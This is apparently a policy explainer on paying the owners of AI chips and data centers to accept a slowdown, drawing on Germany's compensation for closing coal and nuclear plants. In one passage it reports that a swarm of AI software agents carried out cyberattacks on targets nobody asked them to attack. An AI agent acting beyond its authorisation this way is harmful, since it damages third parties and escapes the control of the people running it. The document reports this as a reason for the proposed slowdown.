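# Paying the Owners of AI Compute and Facilities to Accept a Slowdown

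## What is a stranded-asset buyout, and why would a government pay for one?

A stranded asset is an asset that loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because policy, technology or demand has changed. The usual example is a coal plant built to run for forty years that a new law shuts after twenty. A buyout is a payment to an owner for closing, idling or restricting an asset that could otherwise keep running. The best-known buyouts come from energy policy, where Germany paid the owners of coal plants to close them. A government that wanted a slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle do the same with the chips, data centers and contracts behind it. A slowdown here means any binding limit on the pace of AI development, from a cap on training to a freeze on construction, and a pause is a slowdown that stops an activity temporarily.

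The case for paying starts from the fact that a few people with a lot to lose can delay a policy that helps many people a little. Suppose that closing a plant spares ten million people harm worth $10 each and costs the plant's owner $60 million. The public gains $100 million, which is more than the owner loses. But hardly anyone will lobby a legislature over $10, while the owner will spend heavily to protect $60 million. The closure may then stall for years even though most people would be better off with it.

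*Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022) describes this pattern for fossil fuels. The incumbents are the firms, lenders and shareholders who own the assets that a policy would devalue. They start with money and political connections, and existing law tends to suit their industry. They are also a small, well-defined group, whereas the supporters of reform are scattered. Srivastav and Rafaty cite an estimate that opponents of climate policy spent over $2 billion on lobbying the US Congress between 2000 and 2016, roughly ten times as much as environmental organizations and renewable energy companies.

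They also put the politician's choice into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a politician picks the level of ambition that maximizes

W = α[βC₊ + (1 − β)C₋] + (1 − α)[φB₊ + (1 − φ)B₋]

C is the welfare of citizens and B that of businesses, as they perceive it. A plus marks those who gain from a stricter policy and a minus those who lose. The weights run from 0 to 1. Citizens have a weight of α and businesses 1 − α, β is the supporters' share of the citizens' weight, and φ is the supporters' share of the businesses' weight. If α is 0.3 and φ is 0.2, the losing businesses have a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, more than everyone else combined. Srivastav and Rafaty list payments to capital owners among the ways to raise φ in a legislature of this kind (their example is the US Congress). A simpler reading of the formula is that the payment raises B₋, because an owner who is paid to close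 loses less from a strict policy and has less reason to fight it.

They call this "appeasement" and list four other strategies: public and legal pressure, working with incumbents from the inside, reforming institutions, and making the alternatives cheaper. So the existence of powerful losers doesn't by itself show that a government should pay them.

### Buyouts and their neighbors

People often use several terms loosely for any public money that goes to a struggling company. A bailout supports a firm or its lenders after their investment has failed, and the government gets no closure or restriction in return. Unlike a buyout, a subsidy usually pays for more of an activity rather than less. Damages are money a court orders the government to pay for a loss it has already caused, so the government doesn't choose the amount and gets nothing new in return. Nationalization makes the state the owner,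 with or without compensation, and the state can keep running the asset as before.

Two recent AI proposals are easy to confuse with buyouts. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, recommends that Congress turn data centers stranded by a market crash into a public cloud. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership of the two companies, with no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. Both proposals start from a financial failure, after the market has wiped out much of what the owners had. A buyout concerns assets that still earn money, or that their owners expect to.

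In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw. If the government pays the owner of a data center already heading for bankruptcy to shut it down, the contract looks like a buyout, but the public has paid for a closure it would have gotten for free.

### One plant, several losses

People who agree that the owner should get "the loss" may still have different numbers in mind. Suppose a plant cost 100 to build. The owner has already charged 40 of depreciation, the yearly write-down that spreads an asset's cost over its life, so the undepreciated balance, or book value, is 60. The plant's expected future profits are worth 90 in today's money if it keeps running, and the owner can sell the scrap for 10 if it closes tomorrow.

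The owner will point to the 90 in future profits lost because the plant closes early. Selling the scrap recovers 10, so the true loss is 80, and an owner who is free to refuse and doesn't expect a worse outcome from refusing will not accept less. The original cost of 100 is larger but a weak basis for a claim, because past sales have normally recovered the 40 already depreciated.

A taxpayer wants the smallest payment that gets the plant closed. If the government can lawfully order the closure without paying, that payment is zero. If the aim is only to return what the owner spent and hasn't yet recovered, the payment is 60 minus the scrap value of 10, or 50, and the owner gives up the profit it had hoped for.

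The compensation a court prefers depends on which right it thinks the closure infringed. A court that treats the closure as a seizure of property will usually look for market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid. That is close to 90, because a buyer pays for future earnings. If the profit forecast looks too speculative, the court may instead award the spending it can verify, which is closer to 60. If it finds that the owner had no protected right to keep operating, it awards nothing.

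Any part of a payment that exceeds the owner's actual loss is a windfall. Paying 90 and letting the owner keep the scrap produces a windfall of 10. A bad forecast can produce a much larger one. If demand is about to fall and the plant's remaining profits are really worth 30, the loss after scrap is only 20, and even the payment of 50 contains a windfall of 30. The owner usually knows more than the government about the plant's likely profits and has an incentive to present a high forecast.

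A pause complicates the sum again, since the plant reopens. The owner loses the profits from the idle period plus any value the asset loses in that time. That loss of value may be small for a coal plant, but it probably isn't for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, computing power worth 100 today would be worth about 49 after two idle years (0.7 × 0.7), although a slowdown that also held back the development of new chips would reduce the decline.

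### The reasons for and against paying

Supporters of compensation give three reasons. Owners relied on rules that allowed them to build, and it seems unfair to change those rules entirely at their expense. A constitution or an investment treaty may oblige the government to pay, whatever it thinks of the owner's conduct. Payment may also win the consent of people who could otherwise delay or block the policy. Srivastav and Rafaty explain the compensation of slave-owners at abolition this way.

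One objection to a buyout is that the public money might achieve more elsewhere. The prospect of payment can also create moral hazard, encouraging owners to build riskier projects because someone else will bear part of the loss. Finally, a buyout rewards people who profited from a harmful activity, as happened when compensation for the abolition of slavery went to slave-owners.

Different reasons for paying support different amounts. Fairness to an owner who relied on the old rules supports paying the 50 in the example, the money spent and not yet recovered. Winning the owner's political consent requires paying whatever the owner will accept, which can be less than the full loss of 80. Suppose the owner sees an even chance that the government will close the plant without paying. Holding out is then worth 50, the average of 90 if the plant stays open and 10 in scrap if it closes. Leaving aside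 legal fees and any dislike of risk, the owner would do equally well with an offer of 40 plus the scrap. An owner who is sure of a veto has no reason to accept less than 80, so a credible threat to act without payment halves the price of agreement in this case.

Compensation doesn't have to be cash, and it can alienate a policy's supporters as well as win over its opponents. Srivastav and Rafaty describe a "carbon dividends" plan that the Climate Leadership Council, a US advocacy group, promoted from 2015. The plan would have shielded oil and gas companies from lawsuits over damage from their past emissions. Its backers thought that no comprehensive climate law would pass Congress unless the oil majors joined the negotiations. Many environmental groups were outraged, while others cared more about the emissions cuts than about who escaped liability.

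### Why the question has come up for AI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun doing much of the work of building their successors, so capabilities were rising faster than before. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

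Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their work, which Anthropic committed to on its own. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

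The heads of rival laboratories backed Amodei within days. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path, though details remained to be settled. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, replied "Dario is right". He later qualified this, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reported, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That kind of slowdown would leave most of the industry's machines running.

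Pressure for a slowdown had been building over the summer. In July, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked Washington for help in building a slowdown plan. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the path to superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

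Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, did not take the executives' support at face value. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives drive a dangerous race, and pointed out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asked whether such an industry should police itself at all.

A further difficulty for a buyout is that the people who endorsed the slowdown often don't own the machines. Much of the computing power belongs to hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, that build most data centers. Some belongs to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and have usually borrowed heavily to buy them. Embedded evaluators would cost these owners little, but a binding cap on training could cost them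 a lot. A statement from Altman or Hassabis doesn't commit the owners' lenders to anything.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this money as a political obstacle. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. Large investments, including current data-center construction, rest on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. But he classes their influence as reversible, unlike most of the technical obstacles he lists. His preferred rules would also leave existing models in use, so an owner would lose income from large training runs but keep income from running finished models. For the invented plant, the policy would remove only part of the 90.

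Searches of the web and preprint archives, but not news archives, found no government or major institute that has proposed a detailed buyout of AI owners. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a related idea, a government "compute reserve" that would acquire most or all cutting-edge AI chips from the leading manufacturers and so influence the pace of progress. That would pay chipmakers for new chips but would not buy out the owners of existing ones. The chip rules that Astral Codex Ten lists from the AI Futures Project's plan consist of registration, inspections and switches to halt the chips, with no payments.

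The closest thing to a buyout is in a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban the largest training runs and move every cluster bigger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in mid-2025), or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Governments could also buy chips outright, offer inducements such as subsidized electricity to owners who move them, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. For the United States, the draft cites the constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes in return for compensation. The passage on these payments gives no price, formula or budget.

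Scher and colleagues fairly clearly intend compensation to bring forward small owners who are hard to find. They rate it as very useful for rounding up clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give it no rating at 10,000 or above, where satellites and sales records can reveal the hardware anyway. A hyperscaler with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but it would have far more to lose than a small owner from a ban on large training runs.

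## What did Germany get for the money it paid to end coal power?

When Germany decided to close its coal plants, two companies, RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, controlled about 90% of the capacity for burning lignite, a soft brown coal. Ownership of the hard-coal plants was more scattered. The government negotiated payments with the lignite companies and used auctions to set payments for the hard-coal owners.

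In June 2018 the government appointed a Coal Commission with members from politics, business and civil society. In January 2019 the commission proposed ending coal power by 2038, and the coal exit law followed in August 2020. The law limited hard coal and lignite to 15 gigawatts (GW) each by the end of 2022, to 8 GW of hard coal and 9 GW of lignite by April 2030, and to zero after 2038 (European Commission, *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)*, 2021). Coal had supplied 28% of Germany's electricity in 2019.

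Germany also considered three ways of closing plants without paying their owners. If it had relied on the EU's market in emission permits or set a national minimum price for carbon, the government could not have predicted which plants would close or when. Ordering plants to close without compensation would have been predictable, but Germany thought it would interfere more strongly with the owners' property rights.

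The government agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG for ending lignite power. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) gives the government's two reasons for not holding an auction. The first is that lignite holds too little energy to be worth hauling far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine, and closing one plant changes the plan for the whole mine. The second is that an auction with only two bidders would produce little competition.

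Germany also got protection from lawsuits, through a clause against litigation in the contract that parliament approved in January 2021. Lexxion's *The European Commission’s Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case*, an article based on a legal opinion for LEAG, treats this protection as an essential part of what Germany paid for, because both companies gave up favorable legal positions.

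### How Germany justified the lignite payments

The companies couldn't collect the money right away. EU law generally forbids state aid, meaning public money that gives a company an advantage, unless it is justified by general economic development (DW, *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*, 2023). The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether aid meets that test, and it opened an in-depth investigation into the payments in March 2021.

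The coal exit law gave no formula for the two sums, and critics complained to the Commission that nobody could check them. Germany defended the sums with a model of what the plants would have earned. The modelers simulated the European electricity market up to 2040 to get hourly prices. They then worked out when each plant would have run and at what profit, and added up the profits it would have made after its closure date. They discounted both the profits and the payments to present values at 7.5% a year.

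| € billion | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed payment | 2.6 | 1.75 |
| Present value of the payment | 1.337 | 0.565 |
| Present value of forgone profits | 1.525 | 1.291 |
| Forgone profits without the units closing after 2030 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

LEAG's payment shrinks so much because its installments were to run from 2025 to 2039. In the last row of the table, which leaves out four RWE units that were due to close after 2030, RWE's forgone profits came to less than half of the payment. Under the model's assumptions, RWE's plants would otherwise have run for 48 to 70 years, with the last closing as late as 2061. They would have had to keep running until 2051 for the lost profits to exceed the compensation.

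The European Commission doubted that the plants would last so long without expensive upgrades. It also questioned the carbon prices, which came from a 2018 forecast of $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. It asked whether a discount rate of 7.5% allowed for the risk in such distant forecasts. Germany had supplied plant-level data for only two units and hadn't shown how changing the assumptions would affect the result.

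The government's second justification was the cost of closing the mines early. A study it commissioned estimated RWE's additional costs at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, mostly at the Hambach mine, where saving a forest required moving large amounts of soil and managing water. For LEAG's mines in Lusatia, its main region, the study estimated only €14 million to €35 million. LEAG put its own damages at about €2 billion, including payments to staff and the lost value of its mines. The consultants worked from public information and conceded that the companies knew more.

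Environmental groups objected that mine operators already had to restore the land at their own expense. Germany replied that it was covering only the cost that early closure had added. That answers the objection in principle, but it leaves the companies as the best source on how large that added cost is.

### Carbon prices, power prices and the case for overpayment

Many critics thought the plants had little future profit to compensate. Two local energy companies told the Commission that the plants would have left the grid long before without the promise of payment. They cited work by Öko-Institut, a German research institute, and by the think tank Ember, then called Sandbag. Ember asked in the title of its analysis whether Germany's lignite plants were "now worthless". The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, estimated that by 2039 carbon permits would cost RWE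 €19.5 billion and LEAG €39 billion, and concluded that profit was impossible.

The companies replied that the payments didn't cover their losses. RWE argued that it had already spent its money on mines and plants, so those costs didn't affect whether to keep a plant running, and the remaining costs were low. It expected lignite to stay competitive because gas was expensive and nuclear power was ending.

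A rough calculation shows how much the answer depended on the year. A lignite plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh), so it pays roughly the full carbon price on each MWh. Mining the fuel costs another €15.50 per MWh, according to figures Germany used later. In 2020 electricity sold for an average of €30.50 per MWh and carbon cost €25 a tonne, which leaves a loss of €10 per MWh before the plant's own fixed costs. The same calculation gives a surplus of about €28 per MWh in 2021 and €139 in 2022. Even in 2020 the plant might have kept running, because only €3.75 of the mining cost varied with output, and the electricity price covered that plus the carbon cost.

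The critics were right that carbon would become much more expensive. Its average price more than tripled between 2020 and 2022, to €81 a tonne. But the price of electricity rose almost eightfold over the same period, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the cuts in gas supplies.

In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE. It covered only nine units that had already closed or would close by March 2025, and it counted their profits only up to the end of 2026, so it no longer relied on plants running into the 2050s. The consultants took electricity and carbon permit prices from futures contracts, which set a price in advance for delivery months or years later. They used futures prices from the two weeks before closure for the units that had already closed, and from October and November 2022 for the rest. The mining costs came from Öko-Institut.

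On this basis, the profits RWE would lose on eight of the nine units had a present value of about €2.2 billion, compared with €1.7 billion for the compensation. Germany argued that the forecasts were sound because RWE could have locked in those profits by selling its power in advance at the quoted prices. The European Commission approved the payment on December 11, 2023. According to Modern Power Systems, it had concluded that the plants were profitable, that RWE needed an incentive to close them, and that its forgone profits were measurably higher than the compensation.

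ClientEarth, an environmental law group, pointed out that most of the profits in the new calculation belonged to plants that had already closed, so the money covered past losses and didn't bring any closure forward. RWE could answer that it had closed those plants relying on the contract. It shut six units on schedule between 2020 and 2022, before Germany had paid it anything.

The new figures make it hard to argue that RWE came out ahead, but they don't show that €2.6 billion was a good estimate in 2020. The government and RWE agreed on the sum before the jump in power prices that later justified it. If electricity had stayed near its 2020 price while the carbon price rose, the same payment would have included a large windfall for RWE.

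The payment also looks generous compared with the plants' remaining book value. Thirteen of RWE's sixteen units had opened by the mid-1970s, and fourteen would have no book value left when they closed. The other two, Neurath F and G, would still have had about €570 million on the books in March 2030. Eight local energy companies cited a legal paper from the German parliament's research service that concluded the state could in principle close such plants without compensation once their owners had recovered their investment. On that view, the mine costs justify the payment better than the profits do.

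### RWE's earlier exit and LEAG's conditional payment

In October 2022 the government and RWE agreed to end lignite power in the Rhineland by 2030. Three of RWE's newest units, of about 1 GW each, would close in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. The compensation stayed at €2.6 billion. In return, RWE could keep two older units of about 600 megawatts (MW) each on the market for at least 15 more months. This was during an energy crisis, when the units earned far more than expected. The government thought these revenues helped to offset what RWE would lose after 2030.

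RWE also got its money faster. The original contract paid it in 15 equal installments, while the new one pays four of €173 million and then six of €318 million. Discounted at the 7.5% rate from Germany's own model, the change raises the payment's value as of the end of 2019 by about €170 million, or 11%. The early closure therefore did cost Germany money, but not much for eight years of output from 3 GW. The energy company Green Planet Energy argued that rising carbon prices would probably have closed RWE's plants before 2030 anyway. If so, Germany gained little from the new date.

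The date isn't quite final either, because the agreement gave the government until August 15, 2026 to decide whether to hold the three units in a reserve until the end of 2033. Any aid for such a reserve would need separate approval.

LEAG's case took almost two years longer. The Commission insisted on paying in phases to prevent overcompensation, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). LEAG's owner and the economics ministry accepted this in June 2024. World Energy reported that the ministry then divided the sum into about €1.2 billion for social costs and the mines and about €550 million for forgone earnings. The amount for forgone earnings would depend on market conditions, carbon prices and the final closure date.

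The Commission approved the revised measure on November 18, 2025. Its announcement (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*) confirms the two parts but gives no figure for either. The first covers fixed additional costs, including payments to workers who retire early or move to lower-paid jobs. The second covers forgone profits, which the authorities will calculate by formula when each plant closes, in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. Together, the two parts can't exceed €1.75 billion. LEAG signed the contract on December 11, 2025, according to its law firm, Linklaters (2025).

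This design is much better for the taxpayer than a fixed sum because LEAG carries more of the risk. If carbon prices have made its last plants unprofitable by 2038, the formula should yield little for them, and if the plants are still making money, the ceiling limits the bill. The coal case suggests that a buyout of AI owners would raise the same problem and that it would be harder to solve, because nobody can forecast the profits of an AI data center in 2035 with much confidence.

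### How the hard-coal auctions worked

Germany used a reverse auction to pay owners to close their hard-coal plants. Owners bid the payment they would accept, and the lowest bids won. An auction suited these plants because there were enough owners to compete, and because the plants can import their fuel, so closing one doesn't disrupt a nearby mine.

Suppose a government wants to close two of four equally large plants, and their owners would lose €20,000, €40,000, €70,000 and €120,000 per MW. The government doesn't know these figures, but in an auction, an owner who exaggerates their loss may be underbid by a rival and get nothing. If every owner bids their true loss, the government closes the two plants that are cheapest to close and pays their owners €20,000 and €40,000 per MW.

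Owners will usually ask for more than their true loss, though competition limits how much more. If winners receive what they bid, the owners of the two cheapest plants can each ask for almost €70,000, because the third plant's owner would not undercut them below that price. If one company owned the three cheapest plants, no rival would force it to bid below €120,000.

According to *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024), Germany is the only country to have tried this for coal. Owners submitted sealed bids in euros per MW, in rounds spread over several years. Smaller rounds gave the power system time to adjust, but each one attracted fewer bidders. Owners could also gain by waiting, because the last plants running might sell their power at high prices.

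The law therefore threatened to pay owners less, or nothing, if they waited. The lignite talks had lacked a credible threat of this kind. The maximum bid fell over time, and from 2027 the state can order closures without compensation. If too few owners bid in a round, the oldest plant also has to close without compensation.

By January 2023 the auctions had paid for about 10.4 GW of coal capacity to close (calculated from Srivastav and Zaehringer, who give 4,166 MW as 40% of the total). Modern plants, which most people would not have chosen to close first, made up two-thirds of the capacity in the first round. One of them was the nearly new Moorburg plant in Hamburg.

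The ranking rule explains much of this. The authorities ranked bids by the price per tonne of yearly emissions saved, which favoured modern plants because they run for more hours. For example, a modern plant that runs 6,000 hours a year at 0.75 tonnes per MWh emits 4,500 tonnes per MW. If its owner bids €90,000 per MW, the state pays €20 per tonne of yearly emissions. An old plant that runs 2,000 hours at 0.9 tonnes per MWh emits only 1,800 tonnes per MW, so a lower bid of €54,000 per MW comes to €30 a tonne, and the cleaner plant closes first.

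Srivastav and Zaehringer think the auction bought the wrong thing and should have compared plants by emissions per unit of electricity. The German rule has some logic, since closing a busy plant removes more emissions from that site. But some of the lost output has to be replaced, and older coal plants may run longer to supply it. Although no AI source makes this point, a buyout of AI chips could go wrong in the same way if the government paid per chip and got the ones doing the least worrying work.

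The auctions also had trouble with plants that the grid needed. An owner's bid doesn't reflect how much a plant's location matters to the grid, so Germany kept southern plants out of the first round and later added a penalty to their bids. The regulator could also hold a winning plant in reserve. Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest letting owners name a different price for each possible closing year, which would help plants that need a long time to wind down.

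They recommend auctions only where enough separate owners can compete. A handful of hyperscalers build most data centers, so a buyout of the largest AI owners would probably be negotiated, as Germany's lignite closures were. An auction might work better among neoclouds and other smaller owners.

### Paying for closures that would have happened anyway

Economists call a closure "additional" if it would not have happened without the payment. It is hard to believe that the closures in the first hard-coal round were additional, because winners had only one month after the award before they had to stop operating. An owner who still had to move workers and supply heat customers could hardly bid on those terms. Srivastav and Zaehringer note the concern that the short deadline mainly suited owners who were already planning to close.

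Competition helps a little, because an owner who expects to close next year has few profits to lose and can bid low. The state then at least pays less for a closure it didn't need to buy. A negotiation has no such check. The lignite contracts even let an owner close a plant early, for example because it was losing money, and still collect the full compensation. The later formula for LEAG's profits reduces that problem, because the authorities now apply it when a plant actually closes.

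The evidence on what the two lignite companies would have done without payment differs by company. RWE's internal documents showed no plans to close lignite plants within ten years, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had approved mining at two of RWE's sites until 2045 or 2050. This supports RWE's claim that the payment had an effect, although a company may keep a plan on file long after it has stopped making sense.

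LEAG's record is weaker. Vattenfall, the Swedish company that previously owned the plants, had drawn up closure plans when it sold them, and critics noted that some units would now close a year later than Vattenfall had expected. When Germany ran its model on Vattenfall's plans, LEAG's forgone profits had a present value of €371 million, less than the payment's present value of €565 million. Germany preferred a scenario in which LEAG expanded into two new mining areas, though LEAG didn't yet have the permits. The European Commission reported all of this at the start of its investigation, which may explain why LEAG ended up with the stricter terms.

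Even a closure that would not have happened without the payment may not reduce total emissions. The EU caps emissions from power plants by issuing a limited number of permits. If a German plant closes, other emitters can use its permits, and emissions rise elsewhere until they reach the cap, an effect called leakage. Germany promised to cancel permits equal to the emissions saved, less any absorbed by the EU's own mechanism for surplus permits.

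It is unclear how much carbon the money saved. In its revised calculation, Germany estimated a gross saving of 51 million tonnes for the RWE units. Dividing €2.6 billion by that gives about €51 a tonne, but the estimate leaves out the plants that close later and does not subtract emissions that move elsewhere. Germany declined to give a cost per tonne.

### Paying plants to stand idle

The closest energy precedent for a temporary pause is Germany's lignite standby reserve, which predates the coal exit law. The reserve, which the European Commission approved in May 2016, paid owners to keep plants idle for a period before closing them permanently. Critics of the later coal exit deal complained that its payments were higher than the reserve's.

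The 2020 law used the same idea for three lignite units with a total capacity of about 1.6 GW. One LEAG unit was due to stand by for three years from the end of 2025, another LEAG unit for one year from the end of 2027, and an RWE unit for four years from the end of 2029. During this time the units may not sell electricity on the market, but the grid operator can call on them when its other measures have failed. The owners' pay for standing by depends mainly on the profits the units would have made if they had kept running, and it comes on top of the closure compensation.

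The owner may permanently close two of the units after 18 months and still be paid for the full three or four years. The European Commission asked whether the extra payments were necessary, since the plants already had closing dates.

A standby payment buys the public insurance, and Germany soon needed some. After Russia invaded Ukraine, power became so scarce that the government allowed plants that had already stopped under the auctions to return. By January 9, 2023, twelve of them, with 40% of the capacity bought in the auctions, had announced a temporary return. The state could reverse the closures it had paid for as long as the machinery still stood. Srivastav and Zaehringer describe the crisis as extreme, but note that the 2020 bid caps had left no room for such a change in prices.

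A government that paid AI owners to pause would keep that flexibility and face the same temptation to use it. The German formula could be based mainly on forgone profits because an idle lignite plant was near the end of its life anyway. It would suit AI chips less well, because chips that will run again lose value while idle.

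## What happened when Germany closed nuclear plants first and paid later?

In 2011 the German parliament set closing dates for all 17 of the country's nuclear plants and offered the owners nothing, which led to a ten-year dispute over money. With coal, Germany agreed on the payments before most of the plants closed.

### A deal, an extension and a reversal

The owners had already accepted an end to nuclear power. The government and the energy companies negotiated a phase-out in 2000 and 2001, and a 2002 law put it into effect. The law gave each plant an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, rather than a closing date. A plant had to close after using up its allowance. Officials calculated the allowances from an operating life of 32 years, which they considered long enough for owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. Companies could also transfer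 allowances from older plants to newer ones.

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government changed course and sought to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology." On October 28 parliament voted to let the plants generate about 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) more electricity. That was almost twice what remained of their old allowances, and came to about 12 extra years of output per plant. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the last plant could have run until 2036.

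The extension lasted less than a year. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium, and by August a new law had cancelled the 2010 allowances and given every plant a shutdown date. Courthouse News reported that eight plants closed at once and the other nine had until 2022.

Three of the four owners, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, also brought an international claim in 2012.

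### Why the closures were lawful

Under the German constitution, an expropriation always requires compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* held that the closures were not an expropriation. The state expropriates an owner only if it transfers the property to itself or someone else, as when it takes a field to build a road. Closing the reactors transferred nothing to anyone. The companies kept their land and buildings, and the operating licenses had never been their property.

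The closures were therefore a restriction on how the owners could use their property. A German legislature can usually impose such a restriction without paying if the burden is proportionate to the public benefit. On this reasoning, a government would owe compensation if it seized a plant to run it, but might owe nothing if it shut the same plant.

The court gave parliament wide latitude in judging what was proportionate because the state had chosen to promote nuclear power and supported it with public money, and because the technology carried extreme risks and an unsolved waste problem. The companies objected that the government had acted irrationally, since Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The judges agreed that it hadn't, but didn't think parliament needed new findings. When a disaster is very unlikely but could do enormous damage, how much risk to accept is partly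 a political decision, and parliament may respond when the public's view changes. The judges added that a change in political values alone will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments.

Parliament could also cancel the 2010 allowances without paying for them, because the companies had held them for only a few months and had neither bought them nor given up anything to get them. These allowances were by far the most valuable part of the dispute. At the price per MWh that Germany eventually paid for other lost output, the 1,804 TWh they covered would have cost about €60 billion. That figure overstates the loss, since the plants would have produced much of this power in the 2020s and 2030s, but it is still far more than everything Germany did have to pay for.

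### The two losses that required compensation

The 2002 allowances had stronger protection because they were compensation. Before 2002, the owners could run their plants without a time limit. They lost that right and were instead allowed to produce a fixed amount of electricity, which the government promised they could rely on. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament can break such a promise only if keeping it threatens serious harm to the public, and that a new political view of a known risk is not enough.

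Vattenfall stood to lose about 46 TWh, roughly 30% of its original allowance and two-thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010. RWE stood to lose 36 to 42 TWh, only 5% to 6% of its original allowance. Together, these losses equaled about eight and a half years of output from one reactor. The 2002 allowances totaled about 262 reactor-years, so letting the two companies generate this electricity would have added little to the public's risk.

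The two companies had also done worse than their competitors. Before their plants closed, E.ON could have generated at least 35 TWh more than its allowances permitted, and EnBW, the fourth owner, at least 9 TWh more. Vattenfall's Krümmel plant had to close after 27 years, although the 2011 law was supposed to give every plant about 32. The judges found no good reason for the difference. They noted that Parliament could have avoided the shortfalls by assigning the closing dates to the plants differently while keeping the same final date. A better timetable could therefore have avoided much of the eventual bill without giving up the early exit.

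RWE's loss came mainly from the allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had shut permanently before the 2002 law passed. RWE had received that allowance for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, and could use it at other plants. The 2011 law left those plants too little time to use all of it, so the federal government ended up paying for part of that earlier settlement.

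Vattenfall and RWE could in theory have sold their unused allowances to E.ON and EnBW. But those were the only two likely buyers, and they didn't have enough spare capacity to use all the allowances, so they could largely dictate the price. The court didn't think Vattenfall and RWE should have to accept that.

The other loss was money that owners had spent on their plants because of the 2010 extension. Parliament had encouraged this spending, and the owners had no reason to expect a reversal before the next election. The protection covered only investments made between the vote on October 28, 2010, and the moratorium on March 16, 2011. Owners who invested earlier because they relied on the 2009 coalition agreement, which had announced the extension, did so at their own risk.

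RWE said that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A plant by mid-2011 and made no further upgrades. Under the court's approach, it could seek compensation for such upgrades but not for the 12 years of profit they might have brought. The Federal Constitutional Court later reached a similar result in *Constitutional complaints against the Offshore Wind Energy Act partially successful* (2020). Parliament had changed the rules for offshore wind farms and had to compensate developers for what they had spent on planning and surveying under the old law.

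The 2016 judgment didn't set the amount of compensation. Parliament could let some plants run longer, guarantee a fair price for unused allowances, or pay cash. A cash payment didn't have to match the full value of the loss, and owners couldn't collect for both the lost output and the investment behind it. Parliament had until June 30, 2018 to pass a new law, and the closing dates stayed in force in the meantime.

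### The failed law of 2018

At first the government seemed likely to pay much less than the companies had demanded. Clean Energy Wire (2016) reported one reaction to the judgment, that the companies' "billion-euro demands are done for". The compensation law that parliament passed in 2018 would have cost hundreds of millions of euros, according to Courthouse News. The law required the companies to try to sell their allowances before they knew how much compensation they would get.

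Vattenfall went back to court. The Federal Constitutional Court found in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the 2018 law had never taken effect. Parliament had provided that the law would start only once the European Commission approved the payments or gave binding confirmation that they needed no approval. The Commission's competition department had sent only an informal letter, but the environment ministry treated it as binding and announced that the law was in force.

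The law would have failed anyway, because its terms were still unreasonable. For example, one operator might have had its compensation cut twice, according to a research note from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Germany had to start again more than two years after the deadline.

### Vattenfall's arbitration claim

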